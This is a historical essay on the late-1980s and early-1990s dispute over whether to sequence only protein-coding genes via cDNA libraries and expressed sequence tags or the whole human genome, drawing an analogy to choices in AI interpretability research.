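# Sequencing only expressed genes versus the whole human genome

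## Genes, messenger RNA and the DNA that does not code for protein

The human genome is the full set of DNA in a human cell, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. In the late 1980s, biologists preparing to read it disagreed about how much to read. Some wanted to read every letter, at a projected cost of $3 billion over 15 years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024), or about a dollar a letter. Others wanted to begin with the stretches that specify proteins, which biologists then put at roughly 3 percent of the genome. Those 100 million or so letters would have cost about $100 million at the same price per letter. *Gambling on a shortcut to genome sequencing*, a 1991 report on the dispute in the journal *Science*, called the genes "by far the most interesting part".

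Whether sequencing only expressed genes was a good trade-off depended on what the 97 percent of the genome that does not code for protein did, and on how much of the interesting sequence the method would capture. Both answers depend on how a cell makes a protein from a gene.

### From gene to protein

DNA is a long molecule with two strands. Each strand is a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always sits opposite a T on the other, and a C opposite a G, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. Human DNA comes in chromosomes, each a single DNA molecule about 50 million to 250 million letters long. A gene is a stretch of a chromosome that the cell uses to make something, usually a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and they do most of the body's chemical work.

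Beta-globin, part of the hemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood, is a convenient example. Its gene lies on chromosome 11. In a developing red blood cell, enzymes first copy the whole gene into RNA, a less stable chemical relative of DNA, in a step called transcription. The RNA copy is longer than the protein requires, because most mammalian genes come in pieces. The pieces that the cell keeps are called exons, and the stretches between them are introns. (Harvard molecular biologist Walter Gilbert coined both words, according to Robert Cook-Deegan's history of the genome project, *The Gene Wars*.) Beta-globin has three exons and two introns. Before the RNA leaves the nucleus, the cell cuts out the introns and joins the exons end to end to make messenger RNA. Outside the nucleus, other machinery reads the messenger RNA three letters at a time, adding one amino acid for each triplet. The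 finished chain has 146 amino acids, encoded by 438 letters.

Most human genes are much less compact than this one. The US National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) reported that a single gene often ran to more than 10,000 letters, and that genes of 100,000 letters were not uncommon, although an average protein needed only about 1,000 letters of code. The report therefore estimated that the 100,000 genes humans were then thought to have contained 100 million letters of code in total, about 3 percent of the genome.

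The figure of 100,000 genes was a rough guess. Gilbert gave a range of 100,000 to 300,000 in 1986, in *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing*, and the top of that range would make the coding share 10 percent. The true count turned out to be about 20,000. Mattick and Amaral (2022), in *RNA, the Epicenter of Genetic Information*, put the share of the genome that specifies amino acids, called coding DNA, at about 1 percent. Everything else is non-coding DNA, which includes introns, the long stretches between genes, the sequences that switch genes on and off, and some genes whose RNA has its own function and is never translated into protein.

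### What a cDNA contains

Reading only the genes in an unsequenced genome requires finding them first, and they are scattered throughout it. Biologists can avoid this search by using messenger RNA, which the cell makes by copying a gene and removing the introns. Because RNA breaks down easily, they copy it back into DNA before working on it.

Biologists copy messenger RNA into DNA with reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some viruses use to copy their own RNA into DNA. They first extract the RNA from a tissue. Most messenger RNAs end in a long run of A's, so a short string of T's will stick to that end and give the enzyme a place to start. The enzyme then moves along the RNA, adding the matching DNA letter for each RNA letter, and a further reaction adds the second strand to make complementary DNA, or cDNA. The biologists insert each cDNA into a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they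 divide, then grow the bacteria into colonies, each carrying one cDNA. The collection from one tissue is called a cDNA library.

Because a cDNA is copied from messenger RNA, it lacks introns, which the cell has already removed. It also lacks the gene's main switches, which usually lie ahead of the point where transcription begins, or further off, and so are not copied into the messenger RNA. Messenger RNA does include some untranslated letters at each end, which affect where in the cell it goes and how long it lasts. With these ends included, messenger RNA corresponds to about 2 percent of the genome on Mattick and Amaral's figures, twice the coding share. A cDNA therefore contains a little control information, but a biologist cannot tell from it alone what turned the gene on.

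Whole genes can also be missing from a library. The National Research Council pointed out that only a subset of genes is active in a given type of cell at a given time. Bone marrow, where red blood cells form, contains a lot of beta-globin messenger RNA, but a library made from skin or liver would have very little, most of it from stray blood. A gene that is active for a few days in an embryo will appear only if someone makes a library from the right part of an embryo on the right days.

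A cDNA library therefore selects DNA only by whether some cell was copying it into messenger RNA when the biologist took the sample. This works well for finding genes, but it is a good way to identify the DNA that matters only if the rest does little.

### Why biologists thought most of the genome was junk

By the early 1980s many biologists did believe that, and they had better reasons than not knowing what the DNA was for. One reason came from comparing species. In 1972 the geneticist Susumu Ohno pointed out that the human genome is about 750 times the size of that of the bacterium *E. coli*. If the number of genes rose in proportion, humans would have some three million. But lungfish and salamanders can have up to 36 times as much DNA as humans, so by the same rule they would need about 100 million genes, which nobody believed. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet,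 2017) quotes the passage. The puzzle was already called the C-value paradox, after the term for the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, C. A. Thomas coined the name in 1971.

Later measurements have not resolved the puzzle. Palazzo and Gregory (2014) report in *The Case for Junk DNA* that all of the more than 200 salamander genomes studied are between four and 35 times the size of the human genome. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human. A pufferfish has an eighth as much DNA as a human but roughly the same number of protein-coding genes. If most DNA does something necessary, it is hard to see why an onion would need so much more than a human.

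Ohno's second argument was based on mutation rates. Geneticists then thought that a typical gene suffered a harmful mutation about once in 100,000 generations. With 100,000 genes, each child would carry about one new harmful mutation, and with many more genes, natural selection could not remove harmful mutations as fast as they arose. According to Gallagher's *Junk Worth Keeping*, Ohno concluded that humans could keep only about 100,000 genes in working order. The review *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes how other population geneticists estimated a lower number, about 30,000 with a ceiling of 40,000, which was much closer to the truth. Under either estimate, most of the genome had to be something other than protein-coding genes.

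Ohno usually gets credit for the phrase "junk DNA" because of the 1972 talk "So Much 'Junk DNA' in our Genome", although Palazzo and Gregory trace it back to the 1960s. Ohno first used it for broken copies of genes. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. Because one copy still does the job, the other is free to mutate, and it usually stops working. Ohno compared these broken copies to extinct species. Other biologists soon applied the term to many kinds of non-coding DNA, and people have used it loosely ever since. In the strict sense, junk DNA is DNA whose sequence does nothing for the organism, so mutations in it do no harm. Non-coding DNA is a much larger category, and treating the two as the same has caused much of the later confusion.

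Dead genes could not explain the size of a salamander's genome. A more general explanation came in April 1980, when *Nature* printed two papers on "selfish DNA" in the same issue. W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza argued that natural selection acts on DNA inside the cell as well as on whole organisms. In a passage quoted in The Finch and Pea's *Quote of the day* (2012), they described the cell as an environment in which sequences can replicate, mutate and evolve. A sequence that gets copied to new places in the genome will become common there, whether or not it helps the organism. Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick (the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA) had reached the same idea independently.

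Useless DNA can persist because selection removes it slowly, according to a rough calculation by Orgel and Crick (1980) in *Selfish DNA*. If the harm to the organism is proportional to the amount of extra DNA, a useless piece of 1,000 letters in a genome of a billion letters carries a disadvantage of one in a million. Competition between organisms would take several times the reciprocal of that number, or several million generations, to remove it. Meanwhile, new copies keep appearing. Orgel and Crick thought the true disadvantage might well be smaller still.

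They also had evidence from human beta-globin-type genes and from frogs. The four main human genes of this type sit within a stretch of 40,000 letters. The full RNA copies of all four, introns included, total less than 10,000 letters, and the code for four proteins of this size takes only about 1,800, or between 4 and 5 percent of the stretch. Two similar species of the frog *Xenopus* can produce living hybrids even though much of their DNA has diverged in sequence, which suggests that a frog's survival does not depend on the exact sequence of much of it.

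Orgel and Crick wrote that the evidence "suggests, but does not prove" that much DNA is little better than junk, and they took the hypothesis as an assumption for the rest of the paper. All of these arguments concern total amounts of DNA. They give reasons to think that most of the genome is dispensable, but they barely help a biologist who wants to skip some of it decide which parts to skip.

### The switches that biologists already knew

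Biologists had known since the 1960s that at least some non-coding DNA was not junk. In 1966 Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated a protein that shuts off the genes *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. The protein binds to the operator, a short stretch of DNA next to those genes, and blocks transcription. When lactose is available, the protein comes loose and the bacterium starts making the enzymes. The operator does not code for protein, but without it the genes would stay on even when there was no lactose.

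A switch that sits next to its gene is only a small problem for a genes-first plan, because researchers can read a little further on either side. But in animal cells, switches can also work from a distance. In 1981 Julian Banerji, Sandro Rusconi and Walter Schaffner in Zurich put a rabbit beta-globin gene into human cells growing in a dish. The cells made about 200 times as much globin RNA when the inserted DNA also included a short sequence from a monkey virus. This sequence, called an enhancer, worked in either direction and from more than a thousand letters away on either side of the gene. By 1983 researchers had found an enhancer that belonged to the animal itself, inside an intron of a mouse antibody gene. A cDNA omits introns, and nobody knew how many more enhancers there were or how far they lay from their genes.

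As Palazzo and Gregory insist, scientists had not dismissed all non-coding DNA as useless, although later accounts say they had. Orgel and Crick wrote that some of the extra DNA must serve to control genes. They thought that scattered repeats would be good raw material for new switches, because evolution could use copies of one sequence to turn on many genes together. But they doubted that more than a minority of the copies had ended up in useful places, and warned that it would be folly "to hunt obsessively" for a function in every one.

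That was roughly the state of opinion when the first workshop on sequencing the human genome met at Santa Cruz, California, in May 1985. Some participants objected that most human DNA was junk and questioned the point of sequencing it. Robert Sinsheimer, who had called the meeting, disagreed, as he recalls in UC Santa Cruz's *Historical Sketch*. Gilbert, who had isolated the lactose switch, wanted the whole sequence but expected little from most of it. In a memo two days after the workshop, which *The Gene Wars* reprints in part, he predicted that the first 1 percent would be the most rewarding scientifically and the last 90 percent, the introns and the DNA between genes, the least informative.

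Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist who had helped to discover messenger RNA, drew a well-known distinction between junk, which people keep, and garbage, which they throw out. In a 1994 interview, *Extra DNA is kept like junk, not thrown out like garbage*, he explained that extra DNA has to be junk, because garbage would no longer be there. This fits Orgel and Crick's calculation, since a sequence that burdens the organism very little can stay for a very long time. But useful DNA stays too, so a sequence's presence in the genome does not show which kind it is. In another part of the interview, *Differences between human and fish DNA*, Brenner recalls that when lecture audiences asked whether something important might be lying in the junk, he told them he was not worried, because he believed in "leaving problems to the next generation".

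People who study AI models have taken up this history because they face a similar choice. Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behavior by what happens inside its neural network, but too much happens inside a large network for anyone to examine it piece by piece. Researchers can study the parts they judge important, or they can try to account for the whole. The biologists had to decide before they knew what the skipped DNA did, and much of what it does has since been discovered.

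## The proposal to sequence genes first, 1986 to 1990

Most biologists first came across the idea of sequencing the human genome in March 1986, when Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate and president of the Salk Institute, argued in *Science* that it would speed up cancer research. That June, more than 300 people attended a symposium on human molecular biology at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The laboratory's director, James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Crick, arranged an extra evening session to discuss the idea. Cook-Deegan describes the session in *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of *The Gene Wars*.

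### The session of June 3, 1986

Walter Gilbert and the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg chaired the session. Gilbert said that laboratories were sequencing about two million letters of DNA a year, and that at that pace the human genome would take more than a thousand years. He thought ordinary progress might cut this to a hundred years, and that a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years, on the scale of the Space Shuttle project, could finish much sooner. At $1 a letter, he said, the sequence would cost about $3 billion.

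The audience was stunned, and then angry. Many of the younger scientists lived on small research grants and feared that the money for the project would come out of them. Berg asked people to set the cost aside and discuss whether the sequence was worth having, but they ignored him. David Botstein, a geneticist then at MIT, warned against a project that would "indenture all of us, especially the young people". If Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimeter at a time, he said, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. The audience applauded Botstein, who was willing to accept the goal but did not want biologists to give up the power to decide what was important along the way.

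Gilbert replied that Botstein was basically right. He said the work should start with the 1 percent of the genome that had a known biological function, go on to the next 10 percent, and only then finish the rest, with equal resources for each phase. He had ranked the parts of the genome in the same order in a memo after the Santa Cruz workshop a year earlier, and now proposed sequencing them on that schedule.

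The three phases would get equal shares of the money but cover roughly 30 million, 300 million and 2.7 billion letters. With $1 billion for each phase, biologists could spend $33 a letter on the first, about $3.30 on the second and 37 cents on the third. At the 1986 price, $1 billion would have paid for little more than a third of the last phase. So Gilbert was proposing to spend far more per letter on the DNA that biologists already understood, and betting that sequencing would get a lot cheaper before they reached the DNA they didn't understand.

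Gilbert also planned to sequence DNA that does not code for protein. He chose the first 1 percent by known function, which would include a switch like the one he had isolated from *E. coli*, and he meant to sequence the rest eventually. In the symposium's opening talk, the British geneticist Walter Bodmer had already given a reason to think that sequencing in stages would work. He said that there is no point in getting a man a quarter of the way to Mars, but that a quarter of the genome sequence could already be very useful.

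### Objections to reading everything

The session did not settle the matter, and for a while people often joked about sequencing the genome. Robert Weinberg, a cancer biologist at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, pictured geneticists "wading through a sea of drivel" to reach a few small islands of information.

Joseph Gall, a cell biologist at the Carnegie Institution, thought that sequencing everything might be inefficient because genome size is such a poor guide to an organism's complexity. He suggested that biologists instead build physical maps, which show the order of DNA fragments along each chromosome, and sequence individual genes of interest. A large project to catalog and sequence the DNA that codes for proteins might speed up the work on individual genes.

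In July 1986 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of medical research, held a public forum near Washington where a compromise began to form. Biologists would first make maps and improve the technology, then begin sequencing, starting with genes and other regions of interest. The participants left open whether to sequence the whole genome eventually.

Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, was still arguing against sequencing the whole genome in 1990. That July, a few months before the US project officially began, he and his colleagues published a commentary in *Science* asking that any sequencing be aimed at "units within the chromosomes that have functions". In *Yes*, his side of a debate in the magazine *The Scientist*, Davis wrote that biologists had at first thought it obvious that the most valuable DNA to analyze was the DNA they could connect with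 a function or a disease. More than 95 percent of the genome did not seem worth exploring in detail, because it did not code for functions "that we can recognize", and people therefore called it junk "temporarily". Davis accepted that the label might not last, but he did not think this justified paying to sequence the whole genome.

Like Botstein, Davis was worried about grants. In its commentary, his group questioned whether the project deserved funds equivalent to more than 20 percent of all other biomedical research. Cook-Deegan could not find the source of this figure. By his count, the uncommitted part of the project's 1991 budget request was 4 or 5 percent of what the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had for new and competing grants. Davis himself used 5 percent in later testimony to Congress. But researchers did have reason to worry, since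 the share of grant applications that the NIH could fund fell from a third to a quarter during the 1980s.

### Brenner's argument

Sydney Brenner had an argument for doing the genes and stopping there, at least for a generation. Brenner (1990), in *The Human Genome*, a paper for a symposium of the Ciba Foundation in London, argued that sequencing the whole genome was not worthwhile, since so much of it appeared to be repeats with no function. He was still making the case at 77, in an interview with Discover. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

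1. Most of the information is in the genes, and most of the rest of the genome is junk.
2. Money and scientists' time are short.
3. Scientists should do the important things first.
4. The rest can wait for the next generation.

So biologists should sequence the genes now and leave everything else.

Brenner cared as much about young scientists' time as about the money. He recalled asking a lecture hall full of students which of them were sequencing genes for their professors. When hands went up, he told them he had come to liberate them. He thought sequencing did not teach anyone how to do science.

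The argument for sequencing genes first is hard to fault, because it assumes only that a letter of coding DNA is worth more, on average, than a letter of other DNA, and nobody in the dispute denied that. Waiting to sequence the rest could also save money, whether or not it was junk. At $1 a letter, the non-coding 97 percent would cost about $2.9 billion, and a tenfold fall in the price would save $2.6 billion of that. Human DNA would still be there when the price came down. Brenner did not think that waiting was always harmless, and in the same interview he urged biologists to record the genomes of species heading for extinction, starting with those in the ocean.

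The claim about scarce money was only partly right, because it assumed that funds for the whole genome would otherwise go to better biology. Cook-Deegan estimated that by 1992 the NIH genome program brought in about $80 million a year that Congress would not otherwise have given the agency, and took about $25 million from the NIH's existing genetics program. A smaller project might have attracted less money. Davis and his colleagues doubted that the more modest projects could match "the strong political appeal of the original proposal".

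Brenner's claim that most of the rest was junk was weaker, because the evidence for it could not show which stretches were safe to skip. In the *Discover* interview, he replied "Ha!" to people who raised this objection.

### What the national programs did

In November 1986 Brenner proposed a physical map of the human genome to the Medical Research Council, the British government's funder of medical research. He argued that a map would help medical researchers immediately, and that the resources for a complete sequence might never be available. The government agreed in February 1989 to provide £11 million over three years, and the program began that April. In its first year it concentrated on automation and on mapping regions of special interest, then moved toward protein-coding DNA. In 1990 the committee in charge decided that the program's resource center, at Northwick Park Hospital in London,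 would sequence cDNAs from particular tissues and stages of development. The committee expected quick results and hoped that Britain could take the lead in this kind of work.

The British budget was too small to sequence the whole genome, so even someone who valued every letter would have had to choose what to sequence. The £11 million was worth about $19 million at the time. At $1 a letter, that would have paid for about 0.6 percent of the human genome, with nothing left for maps or staff. The program's manager, Tony Vickers, reported in 1991 that nobody in Britain was keen on sequencing at the largest scale, which he considered tedious work with little reward.

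But the same program also put more than £1 million into starting to sequence the entire genome of the nematode *C. elegans*, which Brenner had made famous as a laboratory animal. The council was willing to pay for a whole genome if it was small enough, and the worm's has about 100 million letters of DNA, roughly as many as biologists then thought the coding part of the human genome contained.

The French government made the same division in a program it announced in October 1990. The program had three main goals: to isolate and sequence protein-coding DNA, to support complete sequencing of small genomes such as that of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, and to develop software. Funding came slowly, and Cook-Deegan writes that the program was still a shell well into 1992. A private muscular dystrophy charity paid for most of the successful French work, which was on genome maps.

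Japan's best-known effort aimed to lower the price of sequencing each letter of DNA. From 1981 Akiyoshi Wada, a biophysicist at the University of Tokyo, led a government project with companies including Seiko, Fuji and Hitachi to automate sequencing. Wada aimed for a million letters a day at about 20 cents each, not counting the cost of preparing the DNA. At that rate, the machines would need a little over eight years to read the genome's three billion letters once. In 1988 Wada's successors judged this too optimistic and cut the target to 100,000 letters a day. By 1989 the machines could read about 10,000 a day, and would have needed about 800 years to read the genome.

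The US Department of Energy, the first agency to push for sequencing the whole genome, had been promoting the project since 1986. At a Senate hearing on July 11, 1990, David Galas, who had just taken over the department's biology programs, announced that it would also map and sequence cDNAs. Davis testified against the genome project at the same hearing. The department's genes-first plan came a year before Craig Venter at the NIH published a much faster way to carry one out.

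### The case against sequencing only cDNAs

The fullest answer to the genes-only proposal came before most of these programs existed. In February 1988 a committee of the National Research Council published its advice on whether the United States should map and sequence the genome. The chairman, Bruce Alberts, was a biochemist who had written against big science in biology. Botstein, Brenner and Watson were all members. (Gilbert had been one too, but resigned in 1987 to found a company that would sequence the genome privately.)

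The committee considered whether to sequence only large libraries of cDNAs if 5 percent of the genome or less coded for proteins. Its members favored this for the time being because it was easier to pick out the coding DNA first than to sequence everything. They expected biologists to do most human sequencing in the near future on cDNA clones. They also advised against starting on the whole genome yet. A skilled worker could finish 50,000 to 100,000 letters a year, and the longest continuous piece of human DNA yet sequenced was 150,000 letters long. The committee wanted to spend the first years on maps, better technology and pilot projects of about a million letters.

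But the committee did not want to stop at cDNAs, partly for reasons of efficiency. Selecting DNA also costs money, because someone has to make the libraries and then weed out the many clones that come from the same gene. The committee expected that by the time large-scale sequencing began, this work would take more effort than sequencing the chromosomes from end to end.

The committee did not work this out in figures. Let *r* be the cost of reading a letter and *s* the cost of finding a coding letter to read. With selection, each coding letter costs *s* + *r*. Without selection, if 3 percent of the genome is coding, each coding letter costs *r*/0.03, or about 33*r*, because the biologist has to read about 32 other letters to get it. Selection is therefore cheaper as long as *s* is less than about 32*r*. That limit is about $32 when reading costs $1 a letter, and about 32 cents when reading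 costs a cent. If reading gets cheaper and finding does not, selection eventually costs more than reading the whole genome.

The argument was sound, but it depended on major advances in technology, which were uncertain. The committee acknowledged this assumption, and Wada's machines showed how slowly such advances could come. The committee wanted pilot projects partly because, in its experience, practical problems drive people to invent better methods. A program that needed to read only 100 million letters would have given engineers less reason to build machines that could read three billion.

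The other reason for going beyond cDNAs was that the rest of the genome was "certain to reveal unsuspected sequences having important functions". As an example, the committee cited work by J. Kassis and P. O'Farrell, at the University of California, San Francisco, who had compared 3,500 letters of DNA that control a gene called *engrailed* in two species of fruit fly. A cDNA of *engrailed* would contain almost none of this DNA. Mutations accumulate in DNA that does nothing, so two species come to differ there. But Kassis and O'Farrell found more than 50 short blocks that had stayed the same, and they suspected that most of these were places where proteins bind to control the gene.

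This was weak evidence about the human genome. It was an unpublished result about one gene in an insect with far less DNA than a human, and nobody had yet tested what most of the blocks did. It was also compatible with 90 percent of human DNA being junk. Still, given this result and the enhancers that biologists had been finding since 1981, a cDNA program would very likely miss important sequences, though nobody could say how many.

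It also showed why postponing the control sequences was different from postponing a few more genes. Biologists could use messenger RNA to isolate coding DNA, but in 1988 they had no similar general method for control sequences. The committee's method was to sequence the same region in two species, such as human and mouse, and look for what had not changed. This meant sequencing the junk DNA too, in both species, for a total that the committee put at six billion letters. Sequencing only a little further on either side of each gene would have missed the distant enhancers.

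A cDNA program might not even capture every gene, since no set of tissues was sure to yield every messenger RNA. The committee noted that a library contains many clones from the most active genes and often misses the least active ones. Suppose that one in every 100,000 messenger RNAs in a tissue comes from a particular gene. A biologist who picks 100,000 clones at random from an ideal library has a 37 percent chance of missing that gene, and needs about 300,000 clones to reduce the chance to 5 percent. By then the biologist will have sequenced the most active genes thousands of times. In 1988 researchers were working on "normalized" libraries, in which every gene would appear about equally often. These would help find rare messenger RNAs, but not genes active only in unsampled tissues.

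Everyone involved knew about this problem, but in 1988 it was unclear whether sequencing the whole genome would do better. Although the whole sequence would contain every gene, biologists would still have to find them. The committee wrote that computer programs could already find virtually all of them, apart from the occasional short exon, by looking for long stretches without the triplets that end a protein. Yet in its plans for pilot projects it listed "Will new genes be identified correctly?" as an open question, and it expected biologists to use cDNAs to work out exactly where the coding sequences lay.

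Knowing when to stop collecting genes was a harder problem. The committee thought that a complete catalog of genes would be valuable even before anyone knew what most of them did. A biologist who discovered a new protein in yeast, for example, could look up all of its likely human relatives. But biologists needed a way to check that the catalog was complete, and estimates of the number of human genes ran from 100,000 to 300,000. Someone who had collected 90,000 genes from cDNA libraries might have had 90 percent of them or 30 percent. Finding mostly genes already in the catalog among new clones suggests that it is filling up, but this evidence is biased because the missing genes are the ones that rarely turn up. Progress is easier to check when sequencing chromosomes, because their length is roughly known and the gaps are visible. Biologists can therefore tell how much they have read, though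 not how many of the genes they have recognized.

### Genes first or genes only

These objections count against sequencing only the genes, but they do little to weaken the case for sequencing genes first. Starting with the genes is justified as long as coding DNA carries more information per letter than the rest of the genome. To justify stopping there, one must show that the rest is worth less than it costs to sequence, which gets harder as the price falls.

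Gilbert was clearly for genes first. So was the National Research Council committee, which expected cDNAs to come first in practice and named the complete sequence as the ultimate goal. Weinberg and Davis were much closer to genes only, though Davis wanted to select DNA by function, so switches with a known function would have qualified. Brenner is difficult to place. He joined the committee's consensus for an eventual complete sequence, but two years later he argued that the complete sequence was not worth the effort. These positions are just about consistent if he meant to leave the complete sequence to a later generation.

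The plans also differed in what they left for later researchers. A cDNA library holds almost nothing of the DNA between genes, so anyone who wanted to read that DNA would have to start again. A physical map made from overlapping clones preserves all of the mapped DNA, in order, in a freezer. Gall wanted maps alongside the catalog of coding DNA, and Brenner had described his map to the Medical Research Council as a first step toward the larger sequencing project. A map made it fairly cheap to return to the rest of the genome later, but someone would still have to pay for the sequencing. The British program had no budget for that, so for the time being it would sequence only genes.

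## How expressed sequence tags were made and what the first ones showed, 1991 to 1992

Craig Venter ran a laboratory at the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, part of the NIH, where he studied the proteins that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Around the start of 1990 he asked the NIH genome center, which Watson directed, for money to sequence all of one end of the X chromosome, including the non-coding DNA. At least 30 disease genes lie close together there. Cook-Deegan describes what followed in *The Gene Wars*, in the chapters that begin with *A New Social Contract*. Watson at first offered $5 million. But many molecular biologists opposed sequencing on that scale, and some dismissed the new automated machines as "$100,000 paperweights". Watson backed off, and the center put Venter through the same review as applicants from universities. The reviewers scored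 the proposal too low for funding.

The center told Venter that a revised version would probably succeed, and he started on one that covered parts of several other chromosomes. On April 23, 1991, before the center had finished evaluating it, he withdrew it in a letter to Watson, complaining that the review process "cannot keep pace with the rapid developments in the genome area". He also withdrew it because he had come to think that raw chromosomal sequence was too hard to interpret, and that biologists would need the coding sequences to make sense of it. He planned to sequence those first, from genes all over the genome.

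Brenner and others had been proposing much the same thing for years. Venter added the idea of reading only a short piece of each gene, just enough to recognize it. He could do this without Watson's money because his institute paid for his laboratory, and the Department of Energy, which had just started a cDNA program, gave him additional funding.

### From a brain library to a tag

Venter's group began with commercial cDNA libraries from human brain, including one from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The brain was a sensible place to start because it uses more genes than any other organ. The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (1992) estimated that the brain uses up to 30,000 of the body's 50,000 to 100,000 genes.

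The researchers picked bacterial colonies from the library at random, without knowing which gene each one carried. The National Research Council had expected finding coding DNA to become the main expense of a genes-first plan. Picking clones at random avoids that expense until the same genes start turning up again.

The researchers extracted the small ring of DNA that carried the cDNA from each colony. The letters of the ring next to the cDNA are the same in every clone, so a single primer, a short piece of DNA that sticks to those letters, gives the copying enzyme a place to start on any of them. The reaction mixture contains some altered letters that end the copy wherever the enzyme inserts one. This produces copies of every length, and a colored dye marks which of the four letters each copy ends with. The machine draws the copies through a gel, where short ones travel faster, and a laser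 detects the colors as they pass, so the order of the colors gives the sequence.

After a few hundred letters, copies that differ in length by one letter become hard to tell apart, and mistakes accumulate. Biologists who wanted a reliable sequence therefore read the same DNA several times, on both strands and from different starting points. Venter's group read each clone only once, from one end, and called each read an expressed sequence tag, or EST.

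A computer then compared each tag with GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, and with known proteins. To compare a tag with proteins, the program had to translate it in six ways, since the triplets could begin at any of three positions on either strand. The protein comparison is useful for finding distantly related genes. Several different triplets can specify the same amino acid, so two related genes may have very different DNA sequences while their proteins are still recognizably alike.

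The last step was to find out which chromosome a tag came from. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes millions of copies of the DNA between two primers, and makes nothing if that DNA is absent. Geneticists keep collections of rodent cells that each contain one or a few human chromosomes. If primers from a tag yield a product only in the cells that contain human chromosome 7, the gene is on chromosome 7. A long intron between the primers can spoil the test, because the chromosome has the intron and the cDNA does not. Wilcox, Orpana and colleagues (1992), in *Single pass sequencing and physical and genetic mapping of human brain cDNAs*, took their primers from the untranslated end of the message, where introns are uncommon.

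PCR also made the tags easy to share. *Gambling on a shortcut to genome sequencing* explained that a researcher who wanted a particular tag could look up its sequence in a database and recreate the DNA, without waiting for a clone in the mail.

### The first 609 clones

Mark Adams, Venter and their colleagues published their first results in *Complementary DNA sequencing* (1991), which appeared in *Science* on June 21. They had read 609 clones and got an average of 397 usable letters from each. The machines were 97.7 percent accurate over the first 400 letters, or about nine mistakes per tag. These mistakes hardly interfere with recognizing a gene, since two unrelated sequences agree at only about a quarter of their positions, but they make it much harder to work out the protein, because one missing letter shifts every triplet after it.

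About 22 percent of the clones were useless because they contained no cDNA or only a run of A's from the end of a messenger RNA. Another 32 percent matched human sequences already in the databases. Eight percent, or 48 clones, resembled genes from other species, and 38 percent, or 230 clones, matched nothing in them.

The paper's abstract reports 337 "new genes", more than the 48 and the 230 add up to. The other 59 are tags that matched known human repeats, sequences that occur in many places in the genome. Such a match identifies the repeat but not the gene around it, so it was reasonable to include them. But 337 is the number of tags that had not matched a known human gene, which could be larger than the number of new genes. Two tags from different parts of one message would be counted as two genes. A tag could also come from the unsequenced part of a known gene, and, as Cook-Deegan points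 out, a search would miss the match until someone entered the rest of the sequence. Some clones are also accidents of making the library, such as the "junky" ones described in *Normalization and Subtraction* (Bonaldo, Lennon and Soares, 1996) that consist of pieces of two unrelated messages joined end to end.

The 48 tags that resembled genes from other species were the most informative. One was similar to a yeast gene for part of the enzyme that transcribes genes into RNA. Others were similar to the fruit fly genes for kinesin, a protein that carries material around the cell, and for Notch, which helps direct the development of the embryo. A biologist who studied one of these fly genes could now order primers and start work on the human one. For the 230 tags without a match, researchers knew only that the gene existed and that some brain cells used it.

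The group also assigned 46 tags to chromosomes. Mapping a tag was slower than sequencing it but probably mattered more to people looking for disease genes. In 1983 James Gusella's group had traced Huntington's disease to a region of chromosome 4 by following a DNA marker through affected families, but an international collaboration then needed ten years to find the gene itself. With a catalog of mapped tags, researchers who had traced a disease to a region could start with the genes already known to lie there and check each for mutations in patients.

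### Another 2,375 tags

Eight months later the group had about seven times as many tags. Adams, Dubnick and colleagues (1992), in *Sequence identification of 2,375 human brain genes*, reported reading 2,672 more clones from four brain libraries and getting 2,375 tags from genes in the cell nucleus, a yield of 89 percent, compared with 58 percent for the first batch by the same measure. The two batches together came to 870,769 letters, or about 320 per tag. They covered less than 0.03 percent of the genome but roughly doubled the number of human genes identified by sequencing.

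The paper claimed more than 2,500 new genes for the two batches. The institute announced a lower count, with a little over 1,900 of the 2,375 as new, or about 2,240 with the earlier 337. It also said that only about 200 of the 1,900 had been identified by their similarity to a known gene, so there was still no clue to what nearly nine in ten of them did.

Adams and colleagues thought that their tags might represent as many as 5 percent of human genes, or 2,500 out of an assumed total of 50,000. If the total were 100,000, the share would be 2.5 percent. Humans turned out to have about 20,000 genes, so 2,500 different genes would have been about 12.5 percent of them.

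Venter planned to tag the rest of the genes active in the brain over the next two to five years. The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke gave the rate as 168 genes each working day, which would cover 30,000 genes in about 180 working days, well under a year. The longer schedule makes sense if the group could read 168 clones a day and most of them would be repeats. With 250 working days a year, the group would make between 84,000 and 210,000 reads in two to five years, or roughly three to seven for every gene.

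### What a catalog of tags would cost

The 1991 paper put the cost of sequencing at 12 to 15 cents a letter, so a 397-letter tag cost about $48 to $60. If humans had 100,000 genes, reading one tag from each would cost about $5 million to $6 million, at most a five-hundredth of the $3 billion cost of sequencing the whole genome.

Most of that difference comes from reading less. A hundred thousand tags contain about 40 million letters, one seventy-fifth of the genome. The rest comes from the price, because the $3 billion estimate assumed a dollar a letter and Venter's machines cost about a seventh or an eighth of that per letter. At Venter's price, reading the whole genome once would have cost $360 million to $450 million, but would not have produced a usable sequence. The reads have to overlap so that a computer can put them in order, and each stretch has to be read several times to remove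 errors. Tags don't need overlaps or repeated reads because they only serve as labels.

The two sums therefore bought different things, and a tag also contained much less sequence than a gene. *Method for construction of normalized cDNA libraries* (Soares and Efstratiadis, 1996), a patent on an improved kind of library, gives the average length of a messenger RNA as 2,000 letters. A tag contains about a fifth of that, and some of its letters are wrong.

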